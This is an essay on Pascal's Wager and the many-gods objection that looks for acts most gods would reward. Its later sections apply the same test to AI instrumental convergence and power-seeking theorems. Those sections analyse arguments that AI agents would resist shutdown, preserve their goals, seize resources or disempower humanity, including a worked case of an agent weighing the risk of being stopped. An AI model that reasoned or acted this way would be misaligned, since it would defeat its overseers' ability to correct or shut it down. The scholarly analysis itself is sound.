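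Other versions have a more modest conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Jordan has defended an "ecumenical" response, on which a person should choose one of the theistic hypotheses and hope that it is the right one. Jackson (2023), in *An Epistemic Version of Pascal's Wager*, treats the reward as knowledge, since someone in heaven could ask an omniscient being questions forever. She replies to the many-gods objection that a person can sensibly decide first whether to be a theist and choose a religion later. This works only if the person does choose one in time, or if God rewards theists who belong to no religion.

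The most cautious version is Jackson and Rogers's advice to pay attention to possible infinite outcomes. They accept that a person who follows it may end up without a religion. This makes the advice easy to defend, but Peter still has to find out what to do next.

### Two claims and a test

Even if every god would reward some act, there may be no single act that every god would reward, just as every lock can have a key without one key opening them all. Someone who repeats Pascal's calculation for each god in turn can show, at best, that each of them gives her a reason to worship him. For the gods to give her a shared incentive, there must be a single act that all, or at least most, of them would reward.

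The subtraction that Duncan used to compare Christianity with having no religion works for any two acts. Call the acts *a* and *b*, and let *h* stand for each rival hypothesis in turn. Then *a* beats *b* if:

Sum over all *h* of: credence in *h* × [value of *a* if *h* is true − value of *b* if *h* is true] > 0

This is ordinary expected utility theory, since the sum equals EU(*a*) − EU(*b*). Writing it this way shows which hypotheses matter to the choice. If a god would treat both acts alike, the difference in his column is zero and he drops out. So do a god who saves everyone equally and a god who has already decided whom to save. (The values have to be finite or surreal numbers.)

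The test also helps with one of the two counter-responses to Jordan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that a source of infinite reward could be a "supreme pleasure machine" that works whatever people believe, rather than a god. Like universalism, such a machine undermines the standard wager but has no effect on a comparison of differences. The other counter-response is that there could be a god who rewards people for not wagering on him, and such a god would affect that comparison.

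In the best case for the defender, *a* does at least as well as *b* under every hypothesis and better under at least one with positive credence. The sum is then positive whatever the exact credences are, so nobody has to choose a god. This would also answer Duncan's worry that people can't compare very small credences.

Real cases are seldom so simple, because nearly every religious act requires some sacrifice, which is wasted if there is no god. The ticket valid in all three lotteries had the same drawback and was still well worth buying. So a common act can still be worth choosing when it does worse under some hypotheses, if it does sufficiently better under others.

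### Joining some religion or other

Having some religion rather than none is the most obvious candidate for an act that most gods would reward. But to practise a religion, a person has to choose a particular church, mosque or temple, and an exclusive god will care which one she picks.

In an invented example, a woman has a credence of 0.02 in god A, 0.03 in god B and 0.95 in neither. Each god gives 1,000 units to his own worshippers and nothing to anyone else, and she loses 5 units by spending a lifetime in worship. Worshipping A is worth (0.02 × 1,000) − 5 = 15, worshipping B is worth 25, and ignoring both is worth 0. Jordan's ecumenical conclusion is correct here, since either religion is better than none. But neither religion gives her a chance at both rewards. An act that both gods rewarded, with the same loss of 5 units, would be worth (0.05 × 1,000) − 5 = 45, well above the value of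 either religion.

Jackson and Rogers give a reason to think the rewards may be less exclusive. Followers of many religions are supposed to pray, help the poor, attend services and give away part of their income, so a follower of the wrong religion still does much of what the right one prescribes. If each god gave misguided worshippers half the reward, worshipping B would be worth 35 and worshipping A would be worth 30.

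They make this point in answer to what they call the Homer Simpson objection. The cartoon character worries that if his family has picked the wrong god, every visit to church is making the right one "madder and madder". A jealous god of this kind would rather people had no religion than the wrong one. Suppose A and B each take *J* units from anyone who worships the other and leave unbelievers alone. Then:

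EU(worship A) = 15 − 0.03*J*

EU(worship B) = 25 − 0.02*J*

If *J* is above 500, worshipping A is worse than ignoring both gods. If *J* is above 1,250, worshipping B is worse too, so she does best by worshipping neither, even though each god still offers her 1,000 units for worshipping him. This is the clearest case where every god gives a reason to worship him but there is no common reason to worship.

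Jackson and Rogers argue that a jealous god is unlikely by imagining a couple who invite their two children to a golden wedding anniversary. One child misunderstands what they like and brings a slightly disappointing present. The other ignores the invitation and says that the parents don't exist. Most parents would prefer the first child. But in this story the first child comes to the right party. A person in the wrong religion might be more like a child who takes the present to the neighbours' anniversary and calls them Mum and Dad, and some parents would rather that child had stayed at home.

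The comparison works best for religions that worship the same god under different descriptions, as Jackson and Rogers suggest Christians and Muslims may do. It works less well for religions whose gods are plainly different. The jealous god is also better supported than most of the gods that critics make up. In the Book of Exodus, God describes himself as jealous and forbids the Israelites to worship other gods, while the Ten Commandments don't mention atheism.

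Jackson and Rogers concede that people who find this theology convincing may be rational to stay out of every religion. They add that the objection doesn't apply to versions of the wager without hell, in which everyone who misses heaven ceases to exist. In those versions, *J* is zero. But to rely on them, a person would have to be very confident that there was no hell, because a 10% chance of a penalty of 20,000 counts for as much as a certain penalty of 2,000.

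### Finding out first

Pascal thought it inexcusable to be indifferent to the search for truth, and Franklin recommends that modern readers investigate. Inquiry seems a promising candidate for an act that most gods would reward, because it could help a person whichever god exists.

Suppose the woman can investigate before she worships. Investigating reduces her payoff by 2 units, in addition to the 5 units for worship. If there is a god, she identifies the right one 80% of the time and otherwise worships the wrong one. If there is no god, she still worships one. Investigating is then worth (0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000) − 7 = 33, which is more than either religion was worth to her without it.

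The test shows where the advantage over worshipping B comes from:

| | A exists | B exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Inquire, then worship | 793 | 793 | −7 |
| Worship B | −5 | 995 | −5 |
| Difference | 798 | −202 | −2 |

Multiplying each difference by the credence above it gives 15.96 − 6.06 − 1.9 = 8. Inquiry is better on average, but it is worse if B exists, because she might talk herself out of a religion that was right. If the alternative is ignoring both gods, inquiry is better whichever of them exists, and it wastes 7 units if neither does. So inquiry is a common act for someone who would otherwise be indifferent, but for someone who already has a religion, or is about to join one, it is a gamble that turns out worse if that religion's god exists.

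The conclusion depends on the 80% figure. If she found the right god less than 64% of the time, she would do better to worship B at once, and if she found him less than 14% of the time, she would do better to ignore the matter. Worshipping B at once is also better if she has more than about a 23% chance of dying before she finishes investigating, unless B will let her worship him provisionally in the meantime.

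Duncan gives a reason to doubt that inquiry would succeed so often. Christians who think God saves only Christians usually think he has provided ample evidence for Christianity. Craig, for example, writes that people who reject Christ never do so for lack of evidence. But the wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence. If good evidence exists and they haven't found it yet, inquiry may well be worthwhile, but they will no longer need the wager once they find it. If there is no such evidence, investigating won't help them meet an exclusive god's requirements.

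The success rate would matter less if God rewarded the search itself. One reason to think he might is Jackson's view, in *An Epistemic Version of Pascal's Wager*, that wanting to find the truth may be a more admirable motive than wanting to avoid hell. Even some contrary gods might approve of the search. Saka's Professor's God punishes people who adopt theism out of self-interest, but he has no obvious reason to punish someone who investigates carefully and believes only what the evidence supports. The woman in the example may still displease him, because she worships a god even when her evidence is poor. To be sure of his reward, she would have to worship no god in that case, and so give up the chance of worshipping the right one.

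Jealous gods make inquiry look better. In the next table, the penalty for worshipping the wrong god is either nothing or 2,000 units.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worship A | 15 | −45 |
| Worship B | 25 | −15 |
| Inquire, then worship | 33 | 13 |
| Ignore both | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, inquiry is the only religious option that is still better than doing nothing, because it makes her less likely to worship the wrong god. It stays better than doing nothing unless *J* exceeds 3,300.

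Now add a god who takes 1,000 units from people who inquire and leaves everyone else alone. Call the woman's credence in him *q*, subtract it from the chance that there is no god, and set *J* back to zero. Inquiry is then worth 33 − 1,000*q*. That is less than worshipping B if *q* is above 0.008, and less than ignoring the question if *q* is above 0.033. If she thinks this god is as likely as B, inquiry is worth only 3.

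Whether anyone should give him that much credence is a separate question. The philosopher Randolph Feezell quotes Philo, a character in Hume's *Dialogues*, who says it is contrary to common sense to imagine "any risk hereafter, by the freest use of our reason" and absurd to suppose that God has human passions. This is a good reason to doubt that God would resent being investigated, but also to doubt that he would reward people for worshipping him under the right name. Someone who agrees with Philo should therefore lower her credence in A and B too.

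Some milder gods would also prefer her not to inquire. In John's Gospel, Jesus tells the doubting apostle Thomas that those who believe without seeing are blessed. A god who valued trust in this way might give inquirers a smaller reward rather than send them to hell. If inquirers who found the right god received 750 units instead of 1,000, inquiry would be worth 23, slightly less than worshipping B but still much more than ignoring the question.

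### Whether contrary gods cancel out

Some critics think the exact credence in a contrary god doesn't matter, because the infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. Martin (1983), in *Pascal’s Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, imagines a Perverse Master who gives infinite torment to anyone who believes in a supernatural being, including him, and infinite bliss to anyone who believes in none. Believers in God and unbelievers then both have a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss. Martin treats the gain and the loss as cancelling for each group, which leaves only the finite values, and he thinks these favour unbelief.

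Since ∞ − ∞ is undefined, Martin can't replace it with zero. The cancellation makes better sense if heaven is worth Duncan's *H* and hell is worth −*H*, but the large terms then disappear only if a person's credences in God and the Perverse Master are exactly equal. If *H* is a trillion, a difference of one in a billion between the two credences is worth 2,000 units, which could easily exceed the worldly advantage of unbelief. Two gods that are only roughly equally likely therefore don't cancel in any useful sense.

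Martin argues that whenever a believer adds a god whose rewards upset the balance, the unbeliever can restore it by imagining another god with the opposite policy. The two could go on like this forever, and he concludes that all the infinite values cancel in the long run. But an endless sum like this has no fixed total, for the same reason that the days of heaven and hell have none. Also, imagining a god with the opposite policy doesn't make him as likely as the believer's god.

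Martin also argues, more practically, that in an actual debate an unbeliever can ask the believer to admit that the new god has some positive probability, and the believer can make the same demand in return. This is an improvement because it limits the table to hypotheses that somebody gives some credence. But how much credence they get then matters.

Even if the possible gods' rewards and punishments cancelled out exactly, other benefits could still break the tie between religion and unbelief. Martin says that unbelief encourages people to take responsibility for human problems and saves them from a false belief if there is no god. In his Jamesian wager, Jordan breaks the tie in the same way, but in favor of theism, on the assumption that theists have happier lives.

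Askell asks what evidence could make God exactly as likely to reward belief as to reward unbelief. If the two were balanced, she says, a person could look for a tie-breaker or flip a coin. She lists some evidence for a god who shuns believers, such as his failure to make himself obvious and our ability to follow evidence. She also lists evidence against such a god, namely the testimony for gods who reward belief and our ability to calculate expected utilities, and she suspects that this evidence is stronger. The ability to calculate seems very weak evidence, since people would need it whatever God wanted. The testimony is stronger, though it comes mostly from religions that reject one another.

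Symmetry is easier to defend for possibilities that nobody has any evidence about. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use it against Pascal's mugging, which Jackson and Rogers take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a vast fortune. If the promised sum is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. Hiller and Hasan reply that a person may discount a tiny chance of a great reward when there are many other symmetric possibilities, such as the possibility that another stranger would reward you for keeping the wallet.

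They model this reply on the many-gods objection, and it works well for the purple-slipper god. A god who punishes people for wearing purple slippers is no less credible than one who rewards them, so these possibilities give nobody a reason to wear or avoid them. The reply works less well for Christianity or Islam, because neither has an exact opposite with the same scriptures and witnesses.

Franklin would leave out the stranger gods. He points out that safety engineers at nuclear power plants consider only realistic possibilities, and thinks people choosing a religion should be just as serious. But we can safely ignore a remote possibility, such as a coin landing on its edge, only when little depends on it.

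Even if Duncan is right that nobody can measure these credences finely enough to rank the gods, an act that most gods would reward can still help. Suppose the woman in the example can say only that her credence in the god who punishes inquirers is between 0.001 and 0.02. Inquiry is then worth between 13 and 32. She can't tell whether it is better than worshipping B, which is worth 25, but she knows it is better than ignoring the question. She would no longer know this if her range went up to 0.05.

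### Living well

Good conduct is the remaining candidate, and probably the one that the most gods would approve of. Martin used it in *Atheism: A Philosophical Justification* (1990) to build an atheist's wager, which recommends living a good life without religion.

| | A benevolent god exists | No benevolent god exists |
|---|---|---|
| Live well | ∞ | A good legacy |
| Live badly | −∞ | A bad legacy |

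Martin assumes that a benevolent god would judge people by how they live, so belief makes no difference to the result. Living well has the better result whether or not this god exists, so nobody needs to know how likely this god is.

Most exclusive gods don't affect the comparison between living well and living badly. Suppose a god saves only Christians and ignores how anyone else behaves. A non-Christian would then get the same outcome from this god either way, so the god gives them no reason to prefer one over the other. The same is true of a god who thinks good works can't earn salvation. Only a god who preferred cruelty or dishonesty would count against living well, and few people give such a god much credence.

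Jackson and Rogers argue that even people who expect to be saved have an incentive to do good. If heaven has different levels, a good deed such as giving to the poor might raise a person's happiness there from 10 units a moment to 11, and an extra unit at every moment of eternity adds up to an infinite gain. Askell also thinks the wager gives people strong reasons to act morally, provided they think God is more likely to be good than bad. She writes that even someone who expected forgiveness would probably be unwise to do something they were confident was wrong.

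Yet Martin's table gives a reason to live well, but not to avoid religion. Suppose the woman considering A and B also has a credence of 0.1, taken from the 0.95, in a kind god who rewards anyone decent with 1,000 units. If she lives well, this adds 100 to the value of each option. Worshipping B is now worth 125 and ignoring both A and B is worth 100, so worshipping B is still better by 25. Martin's table makes belief look irrelevant because it has no column for a god who cares whether people believe.

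To show that a decent person should avoid religion, an atheist would have to argue that a god who rewards honest disbelief, such as the Professor's God, is more likely to exist than B. That would again require comparing credences that Duncan thinks nobody can compare.

Duncan thinks religious and nonreligious people can share moral conduct. He considers the view that people are saved by asking God for forgiveness, and replies that recognising a wrong and feeling remorse matter more. A wrongdoer should also ask forgiveness from the people she has harmed, which she can do without believing in God. Duncan also doubts that Christians are more virtuous on average. Even if they were, he argues, this would show only that serious vice is imprudent, and people could avoid vice by other means.

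The gods also have to agree, at least roughly, on what good conduct is. They might well agree about feeding the hungry and keeping promises, but they would disagree about missionary work, which Askell suggests as a way of wagering for people who can't believe at will. A Christian god might reward someone for paying to spread the Gospel, a Muslim god might punish her for leading people astray, and the Professor's God would probably not be pleased either. The more closely a deed is tied to one religion, the less likely the gods of other religions are to reward it. Choosing only deeds that nearly all the gods would approve of therefore doesn't settle religious questions such as whether to go to church.

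## Applying the test to goals that different agents would share

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also argue from a shared incentive, but they consider an agent's possible goals rather than possible gods. They want to predict what a very capable artificial agent would do when nobody knows its goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goals would give such an agent reason to survive, keep those goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

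A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so an agent far cleverer than any person might want only to calculate the digits of pi. It would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off or changed its goal to making paperclips, and more if it had extra computers and electricity. The same goes for an agent that wants to make paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is "existential catastrophe". Bostrom's reasons include that people could get in the machine's way and that they contain atoms it could use.

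Philosophers have often used this kind of argument to reach more cheerful conclusions. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that, on a common reading of Kant, people will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they all have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls based his theory of justice partly on goods that people would want whatever their idea of a good life.

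Asking "which goal?" is not an objection to these arguments if the means really do serve most goals. One has to compare two acts under each hypothesis and consider how likely each hypothesis is, as in the search for an act that most gods would reward.

### Four outcomes

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left road leads to a junction with roads to outcomes A, B and C, and the right road leads only to D. The agent wants to reach its favourite outcome, but an observer doesn't know which one that is.

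| | A | B | C | D | Chance that left is right for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer has no idea | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Observer thinks D likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the left road is the correct choice with probability 3/4. The agent doesn't need to value open options for their own sake, since it only has to go left whenever it wants A, B or C. But if D has a 0.7 probability of being the favourite, perhaps because the agent's developers trained it to want D, the left road is correct with probability 0.3, even though it still leads to three of the four outcomes.

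D could be the outcome in which the agent is switched off. A goal of being switched off resembles a contrary god because it rewards the opposite of what most goals reward. But it weakens the argument less, because an unusual goal counts here only in proportion to its probability. In the standard wager, the rewards are infinite, so a contrary god could upset the wager at any positive credence.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

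Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021). They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function gives the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the agent as much reward as possible.

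In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut itself down permanently. Each room gives it several states to move between. They prove that for most reward functions, entering either room is better than shutting down. They conjecture that optimal agents in the real world would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

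To see what "most" means here, suppose the four outcomes at the fork are worth 10, 5, 2 and 0, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to A, B, C and D. D gets the 10 in six of them, so the left road is best in the other 18, or three quarters. The fraction is the same for any four different numbers, so we don't need to know the actual rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened one of the earlier results from at least half of such rearrangements to at least three quarters. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

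But a count of rearrangements does not show how likely any of them is. The theorem also covers observers who are uncertain about the rewards, by rearranging their credences in the same way. For the observer who gives D a probability of 0.7 and A, B and C 0.1 each, the left road is correct with probability 0.9 if the 0.7 moves to A, B or C, and with probability 0.3 if it stays on D. So three quarters of the rearranged credences favour the left road, yet this observer should still expect the agent to go right. The theorem is true in both rows of the table, so to predict that the agent will go left, the observer must also assume that all rearrangements of its goal are about equally likely.

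Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that assumption. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements under which he would commit a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign the values at random. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of a capable agent with reasonably good training.

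Training sometimes produces the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. This mistaken goal was far from random, since it was closely related to the training task. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from broader data. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. Such an answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do while pursuing a goal over a long period.

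Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, if we divide D at the fork into a hundred slightly different outcomes, and all 103 outcomes are equally likely to be the favourite, the left road's chance falls from 3/4 to 3/103, or about 3%. A defender could accept that agents would choose Dreamland, but then developers would have an easy way to keep them harmless. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. That seems right, but it requires giving up the assumption that made shutdown look so unlikely.

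Optimal policies also differ from real systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses optimal policies to stand in for highly intelligent agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the theorems but leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage. It also mentions that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

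### What follows from random desires

Gallow asks how much follows from ignorance of an agent's desires alone. He imagines a rational agent called Sia and draws its desires at random, giving each possible world a number for how much Sia likes it. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that the number is as likely to be above this average by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that learning Sia's attitude to one world gives no information about its attitude to another.

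If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one act is acquiring resources and the other is giving them away. But Gallow derives three biases for cases where Sia has more options or later choices to make.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one certain outcome, while a third could lead to any of a hundred. The value of the uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, so it will rarely be very high or very low, and one of the certain acts will usually have a higher value. For this result, Gallow also assumes that the random numbers follow a bell curve. In his illustration with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias can be quite small.

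Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. In a game Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are four prizes and each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, the probability that it waits on the first day should be 3/4, as at the fork.

The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. Changing them has one possible result and keeping them has two, so if all three are equally likely to be the best, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow allows that Sia might like or dislike the change for its own sake.

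Only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals, passes this test. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Sia might leave more to chance by enhancing its mind, because it can't predict what it would choose afterwards. A bias towards acts that allow more choices can also work against survival. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it is still alive. If Sia can commit itself to a plan in advance, it is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing may lead to more choices.

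In the online discussion of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader objected that most agents with random desires would take early steps, such as improving technology, to gain more control later. Gallow replied that such plans are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that Gallow was comparing complete plans when he should have been comparing first moves. Even if any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, almost all the best plans could begin with improving technology. The fork shows that this is possible, since A and D are equally likely to be preferred in the first row, but the left road is still correct three times in four. So Gallow's results show that one can't establish a bias toward technology or resources without describing the agent's situation, but not that agents would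 be indifferent to them.

Other readers criticised the random draw. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one, so its attitudes to different worlds are not independent. One reader thought any way of counting "most goals" was arbitrary unless it used the probabilities that an actual training process gives to different goals. This criticism applies to Gallow's negative results as much as to the arguments he attacks.

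### Comparing one kind of power with another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He makes weaker assumptions about the random draw. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but he doesn't require the agent's attitudes to different outcomes to be independent.

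Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the various outcomes. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything another does and more, and will almost certainly choose it if it extends the range in every direction. Gallow had objected that power is trivially useful if it just means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, and that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to get more power.

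He applies this to survival. A surviving agent could do nothing, which would lead to roughly the same outcomes as its destruction, so survival offers everything that destruction does and usually more. Gallow reaches a different result because he lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. He treats surviving and doing nothing as a different world from being destroyed, and Sia may prefer either. They therefore disagree partly about whether agents care only about results or also about their own actions. Tarsney admits that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power.

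Most real choices give up some options to gain others, and Tarsney shows that we can't always rank such choices by power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. It values a good outcome at 1 and a bad one at 0.

| | Exclude one outcome | Favour one outcome |
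|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should exclude the bad outcome, and one that is hard to please should favour the good one. An observer who doesn't know which kind is more common can't say which choice is more likely, so "which goal?" becomes a good objection again.

The objection is weaker when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this prospect would tempt most agents, unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt would require them to give up a great deal. He thinks the general claim that agents with different goals would seek power may predict very little in a world where many agents limit one another, as people do now.

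### Useful, pursued, and pursued without limit

Even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people. He distinguishes three claims: that something would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

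Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of achieving its goal, and extra computers would raise this to 60%. If trying to get them carries a 20% risk that someone will stop the agent for good, its chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so it should not try. If the risk is only 10%, its chance rises to 54%, so it should try. Now suppose it has the computers, and a second batch would raise its chance from 60% to 62%, again with a 10% risk. Trying would lower its chance from 60% to about 56%, so it should not try. More computers would be useful to the agent in all three cases, but it pursues them only in the second.

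Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument depends on an unexamined idea of what it is to promote a goal. The obvious definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this is incomplete without an alternative to compare the act with. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will certainly get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and who will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job but doesn't improve his chances compared with what he would otherwise do. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

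Getting an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an agent that could get a moderate amount would seldom face that choice. The argument is worrying only if an extreme amount is better than a moderate one, and for many goals it isn't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class should avoid the million.

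The test for a common act supports Sharadin here, because it too compares two specific acts. A defender could reply that even the gum buyer might use more money to make sure the shop stays open, and that calculating pi has no natural end. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are as open-ended as calculating pi. He also points out that even if having extreme resources would help, pursuing them may not, because the attempt is difficult and could fail disastrously. These are good replies to a claim about almost all goals, but they are less reassuring about an agent that someone has deliberately given a vast, open-ended task.

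Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but acquiring a warehouse full of computers usually doesn't. This account seems too narrow on its own, because it implies that saving for a house would not promote the goal of owning one. Sharadin says its supporters usually add something about probability, which brings back the need for a comparison.

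Thorstad thinks the power-seeking theorems leave the largest step unsupported. An agent might resist being switched off without wanting to control everybody else, and it could seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to benefit humanity or save the whales. Gallow doubts that getting rid of people would even leave an agent with more choices, since other people's actions often create new decisions. Tarsney agrees that he hasn't shown that AI will be catastrophic, but says a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He is right that a danger can be serious without being likely. But his theorems are about agents with random goals, and he doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be random.

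### Where the parallel with gods breaks down

A person considering the wager doesn't know which god exists, and her own uncertainty is what makes a common act attractive to her.

An agent at the fork is in a different position because it already has its goal. If it wants D, it goes right, even though agents with other goals would go left. The observer's probability of 3/4 only helps predict what the agent will do. The agent would be more like the wagerer if it didn't yet know which outcome it would want when it got there. It would then have its own reason to keep A, B and C open.

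Wagerers can't make a particular god more likely to exist, but observers can reduce their uncertainty about an agent's goals, because developers have some influence over what the agent wants. If developers can reliably train agents to want D, they can raise the probability that an agent wants D from 1/4 to 0.7 or higher. Tarsney says it is unclear how difficult this training will be.

Agents that share an incentive may still want different results. An agent that wants to calculate pi and one that wants to make paperclips would each want electricity for itself, whereas if prayer pleased every god, one person's prayers wouldn't use up another's chance of salvation. Suppose there are ten units of electricity. If each agent needs four, both can have enough, but if each needs eight, they have a reason to fight because the same resource serves both goals. Wanting to preserve their goals can also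 give them a reason to fight, since each agent wants to protect its own goal and may want to change the other's.

Conflict isn't inevitable. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each give way if anyone suggested something else. Each friend has complete power over the order without having to take it from the others. He thinks agents become at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Even then, two agents might do better by trading or sharing than by fighting, depending on what they need and how likely each is to win.

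## Applying the test to unknown values and unknown future AIs

The agent at the fork knows what it wants, but people are often less sure what is worth wanting, or whether anything is. Some have applied the wager to this uncertainty, arguing that searching for what matters loses nothing if nothing does and could be worth a great deal if something does. Others have applied it to future AIs that might reward or punish people for what they do now. Critics of both arguments can ask a version of "which god?", and defenders can reply that a single act would be best on nearly every possibility.

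### An interim goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who later became a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, gave an early version of the search argument in an email discussion. He began with no goals. Either every goal has zero value or at least one doesn't. The first possibility adds nothing to the value of any option, so it can't affect a choice, however likely it is. A person can therefore act as if some goal has value without proving that one does.

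Call the person's credence that something matters *p*. Then for any two acts *a* and *b*:

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = *p* × (value of *a* − value of *b* if something matters) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The result has the same sign whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.001, because the second term drops out, just as a god who saves everyone equally dropped out earlier. The argument also doesn't need an infinite reward or require anyone to believe something at will.

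So far it gives no guidance on what to do. Yudkowsky admitted he had no idea what life was for, but thought a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, could work it out. He concluded that people should build one.

He assumed that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A later version of the argument defines objective value as whatever ideal reasoners would inevitably come to value, wherever they started. Its defenders cite a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Roughly, if two rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current beliefs about some fact are common knowledge between them, they can't still disagree about it. But the theorem is about beliefs, so an agent that wants to calculate pi and one that wants to make paperclips could agree about every fact and still want different things.

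This makes it less likely that objective value, so defined, exists. The wager can still work, since *p* may be tiny. A more serious problem would be if the definition describes the wrong thing. Yudkowsky writes in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that in his earlier argument he had assumed, without noticing, that whatever would compel any mind to act is also what people mean by "right".

### Whether knowledge serves every value

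Hazem Hasan's *When Is Pascal-Wager-esque Reasoning Sound?* (2026) describes a version that doesn't depend on building a superintelligence. His friend Rishi calls it Universalism, which is unrelated to the doctrine that God saves everyone. Rishi argues that we don't yet know the purpose of the universe but could find out by acquiring knowledge, so we should acquire as much as possible. He argues that if the universe has no purpose, it doesn't matter what we pursue.

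Hasan rejects Pascal's own wager for two familiar reasons: God might not reward belief, and people can't believe at will. He thinks Rishi's argument avoids both, because nothing is at stake if there is no purpose, and people can choose to do science. But he isn't convinced that ignorance is the main obstacle, since people might need new kinds of experience, a lot of dialogue, or something nobody has a name for.

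The column headed "something matters" also combines many possible values, much as "God exists" combines many gods. Suppose a foundation with one grant to give can fund research into what is valuable, pay for medical treatment, or keep the money. One of the values it considers possible would forbid the research, perhaps because the experiments would use people without their consent.

| | Welfare matters | Knowledge matters | The research is wrong | Nothing matters |
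|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fund the research | 4 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Treat patients | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

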